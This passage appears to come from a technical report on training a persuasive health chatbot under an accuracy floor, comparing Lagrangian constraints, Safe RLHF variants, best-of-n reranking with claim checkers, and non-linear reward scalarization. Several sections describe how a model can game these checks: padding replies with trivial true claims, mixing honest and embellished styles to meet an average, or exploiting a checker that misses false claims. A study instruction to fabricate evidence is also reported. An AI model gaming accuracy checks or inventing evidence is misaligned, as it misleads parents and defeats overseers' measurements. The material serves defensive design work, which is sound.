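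Peng and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the shortfall. If the penalty is μ per unit of shortfall, C, which falls short by 0.15, scores 10 − 0.15μ, and B wins once μ is above 33.3. Improving a reply's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80 therefore raises its reward during training, whereas under a fixed penalty it would change nothing. The drawback is that replies just below the floor lose very little. A reply with an accuracy of 0.84 and a persuasion of 6 would still beat B unless μ were above 100.

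The per-reply floor also fixes the problem in the example with two groups of listeners, where an average floor of 0.85 selects the policy that is honest when the case is strong and embellishes when it is weak. With a per-reply floor of 0.85 and a fixed penalty above 6, the model is honest with both groups.

For a pooled floor of 88%, the developer can reuse the earlier charge, a reply's false claims minus 12% of all its claims. B is the best style when μ, now the weight on this charge, is between about 1.26 and 2.38. Training is also more stable with a pooled floor. If μ starts at zero, the best style is C, whose positive charge raises μ. Once μ passes 1.26, the best style becomes B, whose charge is zero, so μ stops changing. If a step takes μ above 2.38, the best style becomes A, whose negative charge lowers μ again.

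Nearby floors give policies that still rely heavily on B. A pooled floor of 0.87 leads to 97% B and 3% C, and a floor of 0.90 leads to 44% A and 56% B. The weakness of a pooled floor is that a policy can make up for false claims by padding its output with true ones. At μ = 2, each extra true claim adds 0.24 to the reward, however trivial it is, and each false claim subtracts 1.76. Ten true facts about the history of vaccination would therefore more than offset one false claim about vaccine safety.

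### The augmented Lagrangian

When a model can't mix, the frontier can have a dip, and training with an ordinary multiplier jumps between the outcomes on either side of it. Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova demonstrate this in a blog post on tuning machine-learning models. They call such a frontier concave because they plot losses. When they fixed the multiplier at its theoretically correct value, the constraint had no effect in some runs, and when they let the multiplier adjust, the runs oscillated without settling.

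Their remedy is a method that John Platt and Alan Barr introduced to machine learning in 1988, the modified differential method of multipliers. It damps the swings, and its effect is much like that of the *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a charge for the squared distance from the floor:

$$\mathcal{L}_\rho=\mathbb{E}[P]+\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[a]-a_0\big)-\frac{\rho}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[a]-a_0\big)^2$$

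This form holds until accuracy exceeds the floor by λ/ρ. Beyond that point, extra accuracy does not change the score. In the training loop, the weight on accuracy becomes λ + ρ(a₀ − â), so it rises immediately when accuracy falls short instead of building up over many rounds.

Suppose the floor is 0.88, λ is 15 and ρ is 200:

| Policy | Accuracy | Ordinary Lagrangian | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
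| A | 0.95 | 5.05 | 4.56 |
| B | 0.88 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| C | 0.70 | 7.30 | 4.06 |
| 72% A, 28% C | 0.88 | 5.68 | 5.68 |

Among the three pure styles, C optimises the ordinary Lagrangian and B optimises the augmented one. A model that can't mix styles can therefore learn B, a compromise that no fixed weighting would produce.

A model that can mix still won't choose B. The squared charge applies to average accuracy, and the 72:28 mixture averages exactly 0.88, so it pays nothing and keeps its lead of 0.68 points. (If the developer applied the formula to each reply separately, the mixture would score only 4.42 and B would win, but that is a per-reply penalty and no longer an average floor.)

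For such a model, the augmented Lagrangian helps training reach the mixture. With the update rule of Lu, Lin and colleagues, a floor of 0.85 and ρ = 200, λ rises from 0 to 12, 18, 21 and 22.5, halving its distance from 24 each time. Accuracy rises from 0.73 to 0.79, 0.82 and 0.835, approaching 0.85 without overshooting. This assumes that every round finds the best policy. That generally isn't possible in simulated robot-control tasks, but their method did about as well there as strong existing ones.

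The augmented Lagrangian may also need less tuning than the ordinary one. *Every Sample Counts (2026)* compared the two for fine-tuning language models with a constraint on each example, using a measure of how near the top of a ranking the right answer appears. The best run scored 0.743 with the augmented Lagrangian and 0.711 with the ordinary one. The augmented version's scores stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 as the multiplier's step size varied a hundredfold.

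### The precedent of Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of a multiplier in language-model training. It concerns helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is a precedent for persuasion and accuracy but not direct evidence.

The researchers had annotators rank each pair of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators also labeled each reply, marking it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learned both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that a cost above zero meant a harmful reply. Separating the questions made the annotators more consistent. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

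Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less, but this was hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, with a limit of 0 in the first and −3 in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still drew harmful replies and added them to the training data.

The share of replies to test prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human ratings also rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of head-to-head comparisons with the original model.

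The researchers also compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the middle weights, 1 and 2, did worse than *Safe RLHF*. But with an average limit, some fixed weight should lead to the same policy if training works properly, so this result doesn't show that the multiplier reached a compromise that no fixed weight could. The right weight may have been between those tested, or changing the weight during training may have made training more effective. Repeating the run with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value would have been a useful check.

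An accuracy floor would be easier to interpret than a limit on cost because a claim checker measures the share of claims that are true, while the cost model's zero point depends on how well the model learned the safety labels.

### What later methods change

#### Every reply instead of the average

Peng and colleagues compared their per-reply penalty with *Safe RLHF* on two models:

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
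|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Per-reply penalty | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Per-reply penalty | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

With *Safe RLHF*, the Llama model's average cost was far below the limit of zero, yet almost a quarter of its replies were unsafe. A health agency should worry that a floor on average accuracy would similarly allow many inaccurate replies. The per-reply penalty made unsafe replies rarer without making either model less helpful, but it didn't eliminate them. Training can make failures rarer, but to rule them out, a developer has to check replies before sending them.

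Each unsafe reply raises the penalty in this method and safe replies don't lower it, so Peng and colleagues cap it. They avoid an ordinary Lagrange multiplier because no policy can have fewer than zero violations, so Slater's condition fails and the duality gap may not be zero.

#### Confidence in the result

A model trained to meet a floor may still fall below it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train against a stricter limit than the real one, then test the final model on held-out prompts. If they can't be confident that its average cost is within the real limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

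The same test would work for accuracy. Suppose a chatbot uses A in 64% of conversations and C in 36%, so its average accuracy is 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If a test of 100 replies gave these same figures, the lower 95% confidence limit would be 0.840, and the chatbot would miss a floor of 0.85. With 400 replies, the limit would be just over 0.850, and the chatbot would pass. It would still send C to more than a third of parents, because the limit applies only to average accuracy.

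Chittepu and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, and none of their 30 small trials returned one. They also tried cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Their method met all five, while *Safe RLHF* missed the two strictest, but they ran each only once. The guarantee assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and it relies on the learned cost model's scores.

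#### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a constant penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit. For accuracy, the objective would be

$$\mathbb{E}[P]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;a_0-\mathbb{E}[a]\big)$$

With a floor of 0.85, training selects the 60:40 mix for any λ above 24. Below the floor, raising accuracy reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the persuasion reward. Above the floor, there is no penalty, so training doesn't push accuracy higher. The developer therefore only needs a λ that is high enough. Pandit and colleagues prove that a safe choice is the largest possible reward divided by the shortfall that the developer can tolerate. For a persuasion score of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is 1,000, far more than this example needs. Since the penalty applies to average accuracy,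 it doesn't select B either.

In 1,172 comparisons, human judges found the resulting model's reply more harmless than that of *Safe RLHF* 677 times and less harmless 455 times. They found it more helpful 602 times and less helpful 503 times. The researchers had changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

#### Training directly on comparisons

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) adapts DPO to constraints. For persuasion, a developer would first train a model on pairs in which one reply shifted beliefs more. The increase in a reply's probability from the starting model to this one measures how persuasive the reply is. The developer would then train a second model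 on pairs in which one reply was more accurate, using those probabilities and the multiplier to balance the two goals.

This needs two trained models instead of three, which saves a lot of memory. But pairs show only which reply is more accurate, not whether either reaches 0.85, so the developer still has to measure accuracy to update the multiplier. Du and colleagues also prove their guarantee only for a model picked at random from all the rounds, which Lu, Lin and colleagues criticise as a weakness.

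On the main safety dataset, their models did worse than the final *Safe RLHF* model but matched or beat the other methods. They beat every method on prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers scored those answers for helpfulness and harm, so that result isn't evidence about accuracy.

### Persuasion with a real accuracy constraint

No published study seems to have trained a persuasive language model using a self-adjusting multiplier to enforce an accuracy floor. Existing persuasion experiments mostly leave accuracy out. Liu and colleagues rewarded progress with a simulated listener, and *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models (2025)* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade a larger one. That model also became more persuasive to two other listener models, but its training did not constrain accuracy.

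The fixed penalties in Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment come closest to an accuracy constraint and would be fairly easy to turn into one. The researchers could allow an average of, say, 0.1 invented claims per game, raise the penalty whenever a batch's average exceeded that, and lower it otherwise. Because inventing claims helps most when the real evidence is weak, they would also need to check whether the remaining inventions were concentrated in the weakest cases.

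### How a floor can fail

A floor may be impossible to reach. If the agency asks for an average of 0.97, even a model that always uses A falls short by 0.02, so λ rises by 0.4 every round without end, and persuasion soon stops mattering. At λ = 1,000, an extra 0.001 of accuracy counts as much as a full point of belief shift, so the model has a strong reason to drop any claim that the checker might reject. Capping the multiplier limits the damage. If λ stays at its cap and accuracy is still too low, the floor may be out of reach, and the developer can lower it or give the model better evidence.

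The multiplier can also rise too late. If λ starts at zero, the model trains on persuasion alone at first and may learn to make things up before λ increases. By then it may rarely write honest replies, so reinforcement learning has few of them to reinforce. Starting with a high λ probably helps.

*Safe RLHF* has a particular version of this problem because it adjusts the logarithm of λ by an amount proportional to λ. With the step size from its later rounds and an average cost one unit over the limit, λ takes about 13 updates to go from 1 to 2 but about 225 to go from 0.1 to 1. The penalty would therefore return very slowly after a long period within the limit. Degrave and Korshunova advise against exponential forms of the multiplier for a related reason, which is that the multiplier should be able to reach exactly zero when the model meets the constraint.

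The most serious failure occurs when the model meets the floor only because the checker used in training misses false claims. Suppose it misses half of them. An average C reply has 22 claims, of which 6.6 are false, but the checker finds only 3.3, so measured accuracy is 0.85. C then appears to meet the floor, λ falls to zero, and every parent gets replies in which 30% of the claims are false. A weighted sum with a large enough λ would still favour A, because it keeps rewarding accuracy above the floor.

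Cost models make errors of this size. Pandit and colleagues had people review 1,000 replies from *Safe RLHF*. The reviewers judged more than 700 to be safe, while the paper's cost model marked only 94 as safe. That model was too cautious, but the results of Peng and colleagues suggest that cost models also rate unsafe replies as safe. The cost model rated 96% of their Alpaca model's replies safe, while GPT-4 rated 72% safe on a different set of prompts. A developer should therefore have professional fact-checkers review a random sample of the final model's replies and apply the confidence test to their verdicts.

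## Reranking candidate replies with reward models

Reranking can block a particular inaccurate reply before it is sent, which an accuracy floor in training can't do. At each turn, the model writes n candidate replies. A reward model predicts how persuasive each would be, a claim checker scores each one's accuracy, and a selection rule picks which one to send. A developer can adopt a stricter standard just by changing the rule, which takes minutes and requires no new training run.

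### Three selection rules

A *weighted rule* sends the candidate with the highest P + λa, the same total that weighted-sum training uses. A *filter rule* discards every candidate below an accuracy standard and sends the most persuasive of the rest. A *shortlist rule* takes the few most persuasive candidates and sends the most accurate of those.

Take the three reply styles from before, A (persuasion 4, accuracy 0.95), B (5, 0.88) and C (10, 0.70). Suppose the model uses them equally often and writes 12 candidates per turn. The rules then send:

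| Rule | A | B | C | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, λ = 20 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 9.95 | 0.70 |
| Weighted, λ = 30 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 4.01 | 0.95 |
| Filter at 0.85 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 4.99 | 0.88 |
| Shortlist of six | 6.6% | 75.6% | 17.8% | 5.82 | 0.85 |

The weighted rule sends B less than 1% of the time at any λ, because 12 candidates nearly always include an A or a C with a higher total. The filter rule almost always sends B, because C fails the accuracy standard and A gets no credit for exceeding it. The filter is the per-reply floor from the last section, applied when choosing a reply instead of during training. As before, a developer who cares only about averages would do better to mix A and C.

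The shortlist rule also sends a style B reply most of the time, but it does not guarantee any level of accuracy. Whenever six or more of the 12 candidates are in style C, the shortlist contains only C replies, and the listener gets one in which 30% of the claims are false. The rule would be reasonable only where the checker can rank replies but its scores have no clear meaning on their own.

### What selection can't reach

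Reranking can only choose from replies that the model already writes. If one reply in 1,000 were in style B, a set of 12 candidates would have a 1.2% chance of including one, and the developer would need about 2,300 candidates to raise that chance to 90%.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out exactly how selection changes the probabilities. If the program sends the highest-scoring of n candidates and no two replies have the same score, the probability of sending reply y is

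$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

If no two replies have the same score, choosing the highest-scoring of n independently sampled replies returns reply y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the probability that a single reply scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. With 12 candidates, the probability of the best possible reply rises from 0.001 to 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%. Reranking can make a reply at most n times as probable as it was.

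The overall movement is also limited. The KL divergence from the original model is at most

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 12 candidates, the limit on the divergence is 1.57 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and with 20 it is 2.05. At 1.57 nats, the selected replies are, on a geometric average, at most 4.8 times as probable as they were before reranking. Ten times as many candidates would raise the limit by only 2.2 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula gives an upper bound, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a model has only two possible replies, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many candidates the model writes. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same reply twice, as with most replies of paragraph length.

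The filter and shortlist rules have the same limit as long as they always send one of the n candidates, because they can't send a type of reply more often than it appears among those candidates. But the limit applies to each turn, so the total can reach 11 nats over a conversation with seven replies.

More candidates also bring diminishing returns. With n candidates, the selected reply scores higher than a single reply from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 92% for 12 candidates and 95% for 20. These scores come from the reward model, so the percentages don't measure the effect on real listeners.

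### Reranking with human listeners

The main human evidence comes from the UK political study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants and covered 19 models and 707 political issues.

The reward model was their fine-tuned GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. Besides belief shift, the researchers had it predict the listener's next message and ratings of the conversation, to keep it from overfitting. It then chose each reply from 12 candidates in the second experiment and 20 in the third, on persuasion alone. The effects on agreement, in points out of 100 relative to the control group, were:

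| Model | Candidates | Without reranking | With reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 |

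Reranking made the small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across both Llama models, including versions with the fine-tuning described below, reranking added 2.32 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, and neither change is likely to be due to chance.

The commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Their accuracy fell by 1.20 percentage points in the second experiment and 0.30 in the third, and both drops could easily be due to chance. The extra candidates probably explain little of the larger gains in the third experiment. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is only about 15% further above average than the best of 12. The second experiment also had fewer than 700 people per group for each commercial model, so the difference in gains may be partly due to chance.

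Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from. This can greatly reduce the gain from reranking. Suppose candidates differ in true persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The top-scoring of 12 candidates will score 3.6 points above average but be only 0.7 points more persuasive. If the standard deviation of true persuasiveness halves, the real gain falls to 0.2 points.

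#### Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations

The researchers also fine-tuned both Llama models on 9,270 conversations in which the listener's opinion had moved more than expected from their background and starting view. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. Persuasion rose by 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

One likely reason is that a single person's change of opinion is a very noisy measure. The spread remaining after accounting for people's starting views was about 15 points, far more than the likely difference between a good conversation and an average one. Many of the selected conversations were probably ordinary ones with unusually persuadable listeners. The reward model could average out some of that noise.

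The gain in accuracy is harder to explain. Many of the examples came from GPT-4o, whose claims were more accurate than Llama's, so the Llama models may have learned to make safer claims. But the fine-tuned models also did not receive the eight persuasion-strategy instructions given to the other models, and some of those instructions lower accuracy.

Some of the Llama models used both fine-tuning and reranking. Because the groups were nearly equal in size, adding the two average effects gives the difference between models with both treatments and models with neither. Models with both were about 2.6 points more persuasive, and their share of accurate claims was about 2.7 percentage points higher. The combination therefore seems to have improved both persuasion and accuracy over the original models, even though the reward model did not score accuracy.

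#### The instruction to fabricate

Elsewhere in the second experiment, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. Compared with an instruction to use facts and evidence, this lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.51 percentage points. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.74 to a gain of 0.28.

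This is good evidence that the instruction didn't help much, but weaker evidence that falsehoods don't persuade, because the instruction changed accuracy so little. A comparison across all the experimental conditions also suggests that falsehoods don't persuade. Among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were never reliably more persuasive, and in two of the four analyses they were less persuasive. But weaker models are both less persuasive and less accurate, which could produce this pattern even if individual falsehoods did help.

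### Adding an accuracy filter

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test an accuracy filter. If false claims are only a by-product of making many claims, a filter shouldn't make replies much less persuasive, as long as the candidates it keeps contain as much information as the ones it rejects.

A strict filter could easily break that condition. Suppose each claim has an independent 80% chance of being true, close to the average in the study. A reply with two claims would be entirely true 64% of the time, but one with eight claims only 17% of the time, so a filter that allows no false claims would tend to select short replies. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so losing four claims over a conversation might reduce persuasion by 1.2 points, about half the gain from reranking.

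Many candidates would also contain no checkable claims, since the study's messages averaged only 0.7 each. If the filter passes these replies automatically, a parent who needed an answer may get vague encouragement instead, although the persuasion score should make this less likely.

In the study, all the candidates at a given turn came from the same instruction. The researchers expect that choosing among candidates from several instructions would work better, and it could also improve accuracy. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. A developer could generate some candidates with the facts-and-evidence instruction and others with an instruction to use only accurate arguments, like the one Costello and colleagues tested, then use the filter and the reward model to choose among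 them.

The obvious experiment would compare no reranking, reranking for persuasion alone, and reranking with a filter. Judging from the precision of the existing results, about 2,700 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the loss if the filter removed half of the 2.32-point gain. This experiment would be much smaller than the original study.

### When the checker makes mistakes

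Suppose a fifth of the candidates are accurate enough to send. With a perfect checker, the chance that at least one of 12 passes is

$$1-0.8^{12}=0.93$$

Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are good, and the checker passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 18 good candidates and 8 bad ones pass, so only 69% of those that pass are good. When most candidates are bad, even a checker that is right 90% of the time lets through many bad replies.

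The final choice can make this worse, because the program sends the most persuasive candidate that passed. If persuasiveness is unrelated to accuracy, 69% of the replies it sends are good. But if bad candidates are always more persuasive than good ones, it sends a good reply only when the checker has rejected every bad one, and the share falls to 35%. With 50 candidates the share falls below 2%, because each extra candidate is another chance for the checker to miss a persuasive falsehood.

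The fabrication test suggests that the true figure is closer to 69% than to 35%. Still, reranking for persuasion slightly lowered the Llama models' accuracy, so persuasion and accuracy aren't completely unrelated.

A second checker would help a lot if it made different mistakes. With two independent checkers of this quality, 95% of the candidates that pass both are good, and the chance that at least one of 12 candidates passes both is still 89%. Two checkers that search the same web pages will share many of their mistakes, so a developer should give the second one a different source, such as the health agency's documents.

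### When nothing passes

A 7% chance per turn that no candidate passes becomes a 39% chance that this happens at least once in seven replies. With 20 candidates per turn, the chance over seven replies is 8%.

The real figures could be worse because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 39% of candidates are good enough on half the questions and 1% on the other half. The average is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of 12 candidates is good enough drops from 93% to 56%, and nearly all the failures occur on the hard questions.

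If no candidate passes the filter, the program could generate more candidates, send the most accurate one, or have the model remove the claims that the checker rejected. It could also use a fixed message to tell the parent that it has no reliable answer and refer them to a nurse. Sending the most persuasive candidate anyway would defeat the purpose of the filter.

Generating more candidates is risky if the model can't answer correctly. Suppose every candidate is bad and the checker wrongly passes 10% of them. At least one of 12 will pass 72% of the time, and a program that keeps generating candidates until one passes will always end up sending a bad reply. It is safer to limit the number of candidates and use the referral to a nurse if none passes.

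### The cost of writing twelve replies

If the model writes 12 candidates per turn, it must write 84 for a conversation with seven replies. Each candidate also needs a persuasion score and, if an accuracy filter is used, an accuracy check.

The program can avoid most of the checks by ranking the candidates for persuasion first, then checking them from the top down and stopping at the first that passes. The reply is the same as if it had checked all 12. If 26% of candidates pass regardless of rank, the program needs about 3.7 checks per turn on average. But these checks run one after another, so at five seconds each, the parent would wait almost 20 seconds. A developer with enough computing power might prefer to check all the candidates at once.

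Beirami and colleagues also mention two ways to generate less text. *Speculative rejection* abandons unpromising candidates before they are finished. *Blockwise selection* chooses between short continuations as the reply grows, and generally needs about a tenth as many candidates for a similar result. Both work reasonably well with an accuracy filter, because the program can drop a candidate as soon as it contains a false claim. However, a candidate that has been accurate so far may still make a false claim later.

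### Training the model on the selected replies

A developer can also do the extra computation once, by running the reranker on many practice conversations and fine-tuning the model to imitate the selected replies, which is called *distillation*. Meta used best-of-n selection in this way when it trained Llama 2. With the filter rule, the selected replies would mostly be in style B, so the model would learn to write in that style by default. Distillation can therefore train a single model to make a compromise that no weighting of the two rewards would select.

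Repeating the process also gets around the limit on what the original model writes. Suppose the reply that the rule ranks highest has an initial probability of 0.1%. Selecting from 12 candidates raises this to 1.2%. If the model learns to imitate the selected replies perfectly, a second round raises it to 13% and a third to 82%. Three rounds of 12 have the same effect as one selection from 12³, or 1,728, candidates.

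The scorers' mistakes build up in the same way. If the checker always misses a false claim and the reward model scores it highly, that claim becomes more common with each round. Once the distilled model is in use, its replies may reach the listener unchecked. The developer should have people review a sample of the selected replies before each round, and keep at least one check on the deployed model's replies.

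### Finding the weight without retraining

A health agency that wants an average floor instead of a standard for every reply can use the weighted rule, but it needs the right λ. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, find it without changing the language model. They worked on helpfulness and harmlessness, so their results are a precedent. For persuasion and accuracy, the procedure would be:

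1. Collect a small set of typical prompts and have the model write several replies to each.
2. Score every reply for persuasion and accuracy.
3. For a trial value of λ, weight each reply to a prompt in proportion to exp((P + λa)/β), and work out the weighted average accuracy across prompts.
4. Raise λ if the average is below the floor and lower it if the average is above.

Average accuracy never falls as λ rises, so the search for λ is quick. After that, the program sends the candidate with the highest P + λa.

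Because this is still a weighted rule, it won't select B. Its average accuracy can also fall below the floor, because the calculation assumes a policy that samples replies in proportion to the exponential weights, whereas best-of-n always takes the top candidate. With the three styles, a floor of 0.80 and β = 0.1, the procedure gives λ = 23.84, where the exponential weights produce 40% A and 60% C. But C's total is 0.04 higher than A's at that λ, so best-of-12 returns C 99.2% of the time and average accuracy is only 0.70. Sampling from the 12 candidates in proportion to their exponential weights would roughly restore the intended mix.

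Real scores vary more smoothly than in this example, and the problem didn't appear in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. With best-of-n, values of λ below the calibrated one exceeded the limit on average harm, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Separate reward and cost models scored the Llama version as more helpful than a model trained with SafeDPO, a form of direct preference optimisation with a safety constraint, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best overall balance.

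Changing λ from 0 to well above the calibrated value made almost no difference when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge doesn't clearly separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Alternatively, reranking may have improved the scores without improving the replies much. For accuracy, professional fact-checkers could determine whether the replies themselves improve.

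The researchers also used the calibrated score to steer the model word by word, which avoids generating many full replies. The calibration applies to complete replies, so it is only a rule of thumb when used this way. All three word-by-word methods made the Llama model less harmful but also less helpful than it was without steering, according to the reward model's scores. The strongest method trains a separate model to predict the final score from an unfinished reply. To do the same for accuracy, a developer would need a model that can predict from the first few words of a reply how many false claims the rest will contain.

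## Non-linear ways of combining the two rewards

A filter in reranking selects B because no amount of persuasion makes up for failing the accuracy standard. A developer can build a similar rule into the training reward by using a formula other than a sum. Whether the model learns B depends on the formula and on whether the developer applies it to each reply or to the averages.

### Penalising the larger shortfall

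*Tchebycheff scalarization* measures how far a policy falls short of the best attainable value on each objective, and minimises the larger of the two weighted shortfalls:

$$\max\big(w\,s_P,\;(1-w)\,s_a\big)$$

Here w is the weight on persuasion, and s_P and s_a are the shortfalls in persuasion and accuracy, scaled so that the best of the three styles has 0 and the worst has 1. C has the best persuasion score (10) and A the worst (4), so B, at 5, has a persuasion shortfall of (10 − 5)/(10 − 4) = 5/6, or about 0.83.

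| Style | Persuasion shortfall | Accuracy shortfall | Larger weighted shortfall at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The rule selects B when w is between about 0.22 and 0.55, A when w is lower, and C when it is higher. *DPRM* (2026) points out that a weighted sum lets a strong score on one property compensate for a weak score on another. Judging policies by their larger shortfall doesn't allow this, which is why the rule can select B. Qiu and colleagues proved that for every Pareto-optimal policy, some Tchebycheff weights select it, even if the policies have to be deterministic.

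The weakness of the rule is that it ignores the smaller shortfall. At w = 0.5, B's weighted shortfalls are 0.42 for persuasion and 0.14 for accuracy. If B's accuracy dropped from 0.88 to 0.80, the second number would rise to 0.30 and the larger one would still be 0.42, so the extra false claims would cost nothing. *Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization* fixes this by replacing the maximum with

$$\mu\log\!\Big(e^{\,w s_P/\mu}+e^{\,(1-w)s_a/\mu}\Big)$$

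With μ = 0.1, the same drop in accuracy raises B's loss from 0.423 to 0.444. A larger μ gives the smaller shortfall more influence, but *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the formula approaches a weighted sum as μ grows. At w = 0.4, B is the best style only while μ is below about 0.3. Above that, A is best, as it would be under a weighted sum with the same weights.

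### Before or after averaging

So far each policy has used one style for everyone. If the model can mix styles and the developer applies the rule to its average scores, B loses again. Suppose the model uses C in a share t of conversations and A in the rest. Its average shortfalls are 1 − t for persuasion and t for accuracy, and the larger weighted one is smallest when

$$w(1-t)=(1-w)\,t,\qquad\text{so}\quad t=w$$

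At w = 0.28, the best policy is therefore the mix of 72% A and 28% C. It scores 0.20, compared with 0.23 for B, and a mixture also beats B at every other w. The developer gains control, because w is the share of conversations that get C. Raising w from 0.28 to 0.40 lowers average accuracy from 0.88 to 0.85, without the sudden jump that a weighted sum produces at λ = 24.

If the developer instead applies the rule to each reply and then averages the results, B wins. At w = 0.28, B has the lowest score, 0.23, compared with 0.28 for A and 0.72 for C. The 72:28 mix of A and C scores 0.40, the weighted average of their scores, and no mixture can do better than its best component.

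The two orders of operation are usually called *scalarised expected return* (the utility of the average) and *expected scalarised return* (the average of the utility). They give the same result for a weighted sum, but with a non-linear formula, expectation and scalarization "no longer commute" (*AETDICE*, 2026). *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends the utility of the average when the user benefits from many runs of a policy, and the average of the utility when everything depends on a single run. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades the chance of a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own outcome and not the average over patients. A parent who asks about a vaccine is in much the same position, so a standard of truth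 for every reply should use the average of the utility.

In a conversation with several replies, the developer also has to decide what counts as one outcome. If one reply has an accuracy of 1.00 and the next has 0.70, the conversation averages 0.85 and meets a floor of 0.85, even though the second reply is as inaccurate as any in style C. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, applying the formula at every step, which suits cases where a bad combination at any one step matters. For the chatbot, the developer could check each reply's accuracy, measure belief shift once at the end, and give no reward if any reply fails the check.

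The order also affects how hard the training is. The average of the utility is an ordinary reward, since each reply or conversation has its own score. But the utility of a whole conversation isn't the sum of the utilities of its parts. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the Bellman equation, which many algorithms use to split a total into the reward already received and the reward still to come, therefore no longer holds. An algorithm that scores only finished conversations avoids the problem.

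The utility of the average is harder to maximise, because the value of one reply depends on all the others. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the smallest of several averages by searching for the right weights and training on the weighted sum. In the earlier example of actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the search correctly finds equal weights, but the two extreme actions then have the same weighted score. A policy that always takes one of them scores 0 on the other objective, whereas alternating between them would average 1.5 on both. They therefore add a bonus for randomness. With a bonus of strength 0.1, the policy takes each extreme action 49.8% of the time.

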